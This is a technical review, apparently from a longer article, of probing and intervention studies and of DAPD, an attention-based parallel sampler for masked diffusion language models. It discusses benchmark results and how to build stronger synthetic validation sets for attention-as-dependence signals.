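Probing an untrained model tests whether the input, a random network and the probe are enough to solve the task. This is especially important for Ye and colleagues' method, which trains a change to the input. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found that transformers with frozen random weights could learn tasks such as modular addition when only their input and output layers were trained. Ye and colleagues change the input much less, and their trained model still did much better than the random one, so its training matters. But training might only have taught the model to gather the necessary information in one hidden state, leaving the last step to the probe.

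### Information that is present but not used

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Dawes and colleagues replaced each hidden state x at one layer with x − Px, where P is the projection onto their probes' directions, and ran the model again. On problems that the model had solved, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing the same number of directions along which its hidden states varied most during its reasoning. They also compared it with removing random directions, an easier test because most random directions contain little of that variation.

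Before training the probes, Dawes and colleagues reduced each hidden state to the ten directions with the most variation. When they kept more directions, the probes recovered the tree more accurately, but removing what the probes had found harmed the model's answers less. The extra directions contained information about the tree, but the model relied on it less. Someone who chose the probe by accuracy alone would have picked the one that revealed less about how the model solves the problem. Part of the effect may arise because removing a direction with little variation changes the hidden state less.

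In the opposite intervention, Zhong and colleagues nudged the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, while it was writing its reasoning, so that the probes' output moved closer to the correct graph. This turned some wrong answers into right ones, which shows that the model responds to changes in these directions. But they calculated the nudge from the correct proof, so it may have worked by giving the model a hint. A nudge towards a wrong graph would be a useful comparison. If the model then made the particular mistakes that graph implies, a hint couldn't explain the result.

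In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) extracted dependency graphs from written solutions to 1,671 mathematics problems. They found, in 15 language models, that the steps in these graphs causally contribute to the final answer. This result is about the text the models write, so it doesn't show that they use a graph stored in their hidden states.

Ye and colleagues report no intervention, although their dataset is well suited to one. A researcher could take a quantity that the question doesn't need, change the hidden states until the necessity probe labels it as needed, and check whether the model then computes it in its solution. If the model computed it much more often than after random changes of the same size, it would be using the information the probe reads. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the same information elsewhere.

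## From toy data to large language models

Kim and colleagues use the nine-token result to support DAPD, a sampler for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. DAPD generates text in fewer steps than most competing samplers, often at similar accuracy, but this doesn't prove that its map of dependencies is right. More direct tests of the map do show a link between attention and dependence in large models, though it seems much weaker than in the toy data.

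### How DAPD picks a batch

At each step, DAPD works as follows:

1. Run the model and compute the edge score for every pair of masked tokens.
2. Join two tokens with an edge if their score is above a threshold.
3. List the tokens by their degree proxy, highest first.
4. Go down the list and add each token to the batch unless it has an edge to one already there.
5. Fill the whole batch, then start again with the tokens that are still masked.

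DAPD adapts the Welsh–Powell algorithm of 1967, which colours the points of a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour, while trying to use few colours. Each colour in DAPD is a batch, so fewer colours mean fewer steps.

Suppose DAPD had the true triangles of the nine-token dataset instead of attention scores:

| Step | Degrees among the masked tokens | Tokens filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 for X2, X3 and X4; 2 for the rest | X2, X4 |
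| 2 | 2 for X3; 1 for the rest | X3, X1, X5 |
| 3 | 0 for all | Y1, Y2, Y3, Y4 |

In the first step, DAPD takes X2, skips X3 because it has an edge to X2, and takes X4. Every other token has an edge to X2 or X4, so the batch ends. Only the edges X3–Y2, X3–Y3, X1–Y1 and X5–Y4 remain, so DAPD can fill the other three X tokens together in the second step. The visible tokens then determine all four Y tokens, which DAPD fills in the third. The sequence takes three steps instead of nine, with no error, however DAPD breaks ties between tokens of equal degree. DAPD can't match the two-step solution described earlier because the three tokens of a triangle always need three batches.

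The order of the list matters. The largest batches without an edge have four tokens, and Y1 to Y4 is one such batch. A sampler that always took the largest batch could fill these four first, then X1, X3 and X5, then X2 and X4, which also takes three steps. But once the Y tokens are visible, any one X token determines the other four, so filling X1, X3 and X5 independently gives a consistent result only one time in nine. Kim and colleagues put high-degree tokens first to save steps. In this example, that order also avoids an error that the triangles don't show.

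The trained toy models would probably start correctly too. On a blank sequence, the average order violation rate rounded to 0.00, whereas a ranking based only on distances can't get below 0.125. But Kim and colleagues filled the toy sequences one token at a time and don't report running DAPD on them. Counting how many of DAPD's sequences satisfy all four rules would have tested the whole method, including the threshold.

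### What carries over to LLaDA and Dream

DAPD applies little from the toy experiment to the large models beyond the choice of late layers. In LLaDA and Dream, it averages over the last 30% of layers, or about ten in a 32-layer model.

Other researchers who read dependence from attention in the same models chose different layers. *Cluster-Level Attention-Guided Parallel Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averages the last four, including when it reruns DAPD for comparison. *Weak Ties, Strong Signals* (2026) averages all layers. Sahin and colleagues, who use only the final layer, compared it with two others on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. With eight tokens filled per step, LLaDA solved 5.5% of the problems without attention, 9.8% with attention from the first layer, 15.2% with a middle layer and 20.1% with the final one. So the finding that later layers work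 better seems to transfer. The comparison didn't include averages over several layers, so it doesn't test the 30% rule.

Kim and colleagues chose the threshold's starting value by looking at the distribution of edge scores in each large model, not in the toy data, and they raise the threshold as generation proceeds. For LLaDA, it rises from 0.01 to 0.05 on mathematics and to 0.15 on code, so late in generation a score of 0.1 counts as an edge in a mathematics answer but not in a program.

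*PIG* (2026) reran DAPD's published code and showed how sensitive the graph is to the input. With the original prompt format, the rerun matched the published step counts on HumanEval exactly. With a chat format and the same threshold, DAPD needed 27 passes instead of 45. Some of the difference may arise because the model writes different text in a chat, but a threshold that suits one format may also be wrong for another.

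The full version of DAPD also uses confidence, the probability of the most likely token. It multiplies each token's degree proxy by its confidence before sorting. Once fewer than half of the tokens are still masked, it also uses a shortcut for tokens with confidence above 90%.

### Benchmark results

Kim and colleagues compared DAPD with Fast-dLLM, which fills every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and with two other samplers. All answers had at most 256 tokens. When Fast-dLLM could fill LLaDA's whole answer in any order, it often ended the text too early, and its accuracy collapsed. Kim and colleagues therefore ran it in two other ways: in four blocks from left to right, or in one block with the end-of-text token suppressed. DAPD used one block. Each cell gives accuracy and average steps:

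| Task for LLaDA | Fast-dLLM, four blocks | Fast-dLLM, one block | DAPD, one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 20.6%, 41.5 | 40.4%, 153.1 | 40.4%, 37.6 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 37.2%, 92.1 | 37.2%, 107.9 | 36.6%, 45.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8%, 72.8 | 68.5%, 110.0 | 71.7%, 48.9 |
| Math500 (harder mathematics) | 28.0%, 95.6 | 27.8%, 132.9 | 29.0%, 58.8 |
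| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.3%, 100.0 | 64.7%, 178.4 | 62.0%, 50.1 |

Compared with four-block Fast-dLLM, DAPD nearly doubles accuracy on MBPP and loses five points on GSM8K. The middle column suggests that both differences have more to do with the number of blocks than with dependence. With one block, Fast-dLLM also reaches 40.4% on MBPP and falls below DAPD on GSM8K. DAPD is still much faster, taking 2.2 to 4.1 times fewer steps than one-block Fast-dLLM, with accuracy between 2.7 points lower and 3.2 points higher. Taking fewer steps also shortens the running time, because the graph calculations take little time compared with a pass through the model.

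On Dream, where all samplers used one block, DAPD beat Fast-dLLM on MBPP by 46.4% to 30.6%, again with fewer steps. On HumanEval, DAPD scored 42.1%, while KLASS, a sampler that also checks whether predictions have stopped changing between steps, scored 59.8% with only about a fifth more steps.

The results are also mixed on *ParallelBench* (2025), a benchmark for filling several positions at once. DAPD scored 88.2 at writing sentences from given words, compared with 78.2 for Fast-dLLM. On operations such as sorting or shuffling a list, the two scored about the same, but DAPD took nearly twice as many steps.

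Kim and colleagues also designed a test in which much of the true structure is known. They put five unrelated trivia questions into each prompt, so tokens in different answers should be nearly independent. Over 500 prompts, LLaDA answered 52.64% of the questions correctly when it filled in one token at a time, which took 256 steps. With DAPD, it answered 52.08% correctly in 66.2 steps. Fast-dLLM matched DAPD's accuracy but needed 124.4 steps, because it mostly extended existing text, while DAPD worked on all five answers at once.

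### Why better decoding is only indirect evidence

A sampler can save steps even with a poor attention map. If attention reflected only the distance between tokens, DAPD would fill distant tokens together, and in the five-question test these usually belong to different answers. A sampler with no map could split the 256 positions into five equal parts and fill one token in each part per step. It would finish in about 51 steps, though its accuracy is unknown. Sahin and colleagues mention an existing scheduler that groups spaced-out positions. It would be a natural baseline, but Kim and colleagues don't compare DAPD with it.

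*Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) examined the final layer of Dream on mathematics problems and found that most tokens attend mainly to themselves and their immediate neighbours. Each token also attended to largely the same positions throughout generation, regardless of what was masked. The true dependence between masked tokens can change whenever a token becomes visible, as in the nine-token dataset, and an attention map that barely changes would not show these changes.

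The five-question test could provide direct evidence if Kim and colleagues compared edge scores within answers to those between answers. To rule out distance as an explanation, they could look at the boundaries, where the last words of one answer are next to the first words of another.

Controls on the sampler would also help. When Oved and Wolf shuffled their reveal-based scores among the pairs, accuracy fell sharply on both GSM8K and MBPP, where it dropped from 29.0% to 8.6%. They also replaced the scores with a small constant that made the sampler fill more tokens at once. Accuracy then stayed about the same, but the sampler needed 44% to 46% more steps. Together, these controls show how much knowing which pairs interact improves their sampler. For DAPD, a third control with scores based only on distance would be just as important.

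A different application has the same weakness. *Weak Ties, Strong Signals* tries to detect whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data by masking some of its tokens and checking how well the model predicts them. Detection had an AUC of 0.87 when the masked tokens had low attention to one another, 0.81 when they were chosen at random, and 0.57 when they had high attention to one another. These results fit the idea that attention measures dependence, but the tokens' positions could also explain them. Tokens with high mutual attention are probably often neighbours, and masking a cluster of neighbours removes the most useful context for all of them. The paper notes that its proxy "does not directly measure conditional mutual information".

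### Comparing attention with the effect of a reveal

Sahin and colleagues checked the attention map itself. They ran LLaDA and Dream on 100 problems from each of four benchmarks and paused each answer at five points, each time when the sampler was about to fill eight tokens. They revealed only the token with the highest confidence and measured how much the predictions for the other seven changed. Then they compared these changes with the attention from each of the seven to the revealed token.

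The average rank correlation among the seven tokens ranged from 0.20 to 0.44, depending on the model and benchmark. If the values are roughly normally distributed, attention ranks the more strongly affected of two tokens higher 57% to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In the toy data, an edge scored above a non-edge about 93% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because separating edges from non-edges is easier than ranking tokens that may all depend a little on the revealed one. The eight tokens were also the ones the model was most confident about, which leaves less change to detect. Still, attention is clearly a weaker guide here than the toy score suggests.

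Multiplying attention by the revealed token's uncertainty raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.28–0.55 to 0.78–0.84. Much of this improvement probably comes from the uncertainty itself, since revealing a token the model was already sure of can't change much. The revealed token is the same throughout each group of seven, so the extra factor doesn't change the ranking within a group.

They also tested the large models on lists of short equations, such as A + B + C = D or max{A, B, C} = D, with some of the numbers masked. Masked numbers depend on each other only if they are in the same equation. In LLaDA, attention between numbers in the same equation was 3.8 times as high as attention between numbers in different equations. In Dream, it was 2.0 times as high. The toy models had a ratio of 2.2. But numbers in the same equation are also closer together, so distance could again explain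 part of the difference. Comparing attention between the last two numbers of an equation with attention between its last number and the first number of the next equation would help to separate the effect of distance from that of dependency.

### A measurement that worked on synthetic data

Asadov and colleagues show how much results can differ between synthetic data and a large model, even when the measurement doesn't use attention. They estimate the total correlation of four masked tokens by subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the separate entropies. They take the separate entropies from one pass. For the joint entropy, they reveal the tokens one at a time in random order, add up the entropy of each prediction, and average over 64 orders.

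On list operations from *ParallelBench*, for which the total correlation has an exact formula, the estimates were within 0.0087 bits of the true values. They were less reliable on real text. For the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, the estimate was typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits below the actual loss from filling in the tokens together, both on prose and when all later text was masked. For one version of Dream, the gap on prose was about 4 to 6 bits. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true total correlation. The method assumes that the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, which is true of the exact synthetic probabilities but not of those from the large models. The estimates for the two base models were still useful for ranking, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 with the actual loss.

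Conclusions about which rule works best didn't transfer either. The gap between the two highest probabilities outperformed confidence on synthetic data but not on real models. Asadov and colleagues also found that every rule they tried had a perfect AUC for telling safe groups of tokens from unsafe ones on the synthetic tasks. In those tasks, tokens were independent only when the model was certain of all of them, so any measure of certainty could separate the groups. In real text, two tokens can be very uncertain and still independent, so the perfect scores don't show that the rules are good.

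A simple indexing error can also distort the results. LLaDA predicts a masked token at that token's own position, while Dream's output at position i is its prediction for position i + 1. Reading Dream's output one position off produces no error message, and the numbers look plausible. One measure of inconsistency is how much a sequence's log-probability changes when the tokens are revealed in a different order. The error raised this measure from 0.18–0.59 bits to 6.9–8.3 bits, an increase of 14 to 41 times. It also made a clear relationship between low confidence and decoding errors vanish in one version of Dream and reverse in another.

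Asadov and colleagues detect the mistake by hiding known tokens and checking which output position gives them the highest probability. The same shift affects Dream's attention maps, where the attention that directly feeds the prediction for position i is in row i − 1. DAPD's edge score is defined without this shift, so anyone who reuses it on Dream should check how the code handles it. Testing on a toy model that predicts every token in place would not reveal the problem.

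### Recovering the order of text from shuffled positions

*OrderGPT* provides a test on real data where part of the structure is known. It assigns each position a random label at the start of training and uses the same labels for every text. For example, the first word might always have label 57 and the second label 12. The model learns to predict tokens in random order and is never given information about which labels were originally neighbours. This is the simple version of the shuffled-positions control that the nine-token experiment lacks.

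The method then turns the averaged attention into a score Wᵢⱼ for each pair and looks for coordinates z that keep strongly linked positions close together. It minimises

Σ Wᵢⱼ · (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

over all pairs, with the mean and overall size of the coordinates fixed so that they can't all be equal. Sorting the coordinates gives an order. To choose between this order and its reverse, the method takes the one in which later tokens attend more to earlier ones.

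On passages of 80 tokens, the resulting order matched the original left-to-right order with a Kendall's tau of 0.989. Tau is the share of token pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 17 of the 3,160 pairs were reversed. A small network trained to predict the order from attention reached 0.999, and 0.997 on passages of 1,024 tokens.

This is good evidence that attention can reflect structure in real text without any built-in preference for nearby positions. However, the structure is simple, since neighbouring words are related in almost every text and pairwise statistics are enough to detect this. The experiment recovers one order for all texts, so it doesn't show whether attention can find the particular words that depend on each other in one sentence.

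The method also gave sensible results on data without a natural order. In a dataset of human poses with 133 points on the body, attention formed groups that matched the face, the hands, and the body with the feet. In census data, the method placed strongly linked columns an average of 17.9 apart, compared with 23.2 in the original order. The census result is weaker evidence, because the links come from attention and the method chooses its order to keep linked columns close.

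### What a stronger validation set needs

The most important improvement would be a graph that changes with the content of the sequence. Suppose A, B and C are free tokens and a visible token S is either 1 or 2. If S is 1, the rule is Y = (A + B) mod 3, and if S is 2, it is Y = (A + C) mod 3. B–Y should then score higher than C–Y when S is 1, and lower when S is 2. A fixed map of positions gives each pair the same score in both cases, so it gets exactly half of these comparisons right, while a map that follows the content can get all of them right. The sequence also has no names marking which tokens belong together, so the model can't find them by matching names.

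Adding noise would make the data more like text, where few rules are exact. It would also give the edges different strengths, as in the noisy version of the nine-token dataset. Researchers could then check whether stronger dependencies get higher scores, which matters for a sampler that uses a threshold. They could also compare the model's predictions with the exact probabilities to see how well it has learned the data.

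The set should include distractors, which are tokens that take part in no rule. Some should be highly uncertain, so that a signal can't score well just by measuring uncertainty, and some should stand next to tokens they are unrelated to. The set should have many distractors, because most pairs of tokens in a long text are probably close to independent. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the edges and wrongly flags 11% of the non-edges, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.93 allows. In a blank nine-token sequence, about four out of five flagged pairs would be real edges. In a text of 256 tokens with four edges each, the same rates would give about 410 real edges and 3,500 false ones, so only about one flagged pair in ten would be real, and the map would be useless to a reader.

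The data should include rules of several sizes because a signal that detects copied tokens may miss triples, and one that detects triples may miss rules with four or more tokens. Each size should get its own score, since an average could hide a complete failure on one size. Researchers should also run the sampler on the data and count how many rules its output breaks. This would catch dependencies that no score for pairs can reveal, such as the one among the four Y tokens, which depend on one another only jointly.

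Finally, the test should include large models. Sahin and colleagues' equations show that this is possible with ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning could teach a model less familiar rules. Researchers could choose the layers and the threshold on some types of graph and test them on others, using several prompt formats. If the threshold had to change each time, as the rerun in *PIG* suggests it might, the signal could still rank pairs correctly within one text, but scores wouldn't be comparable across texts.
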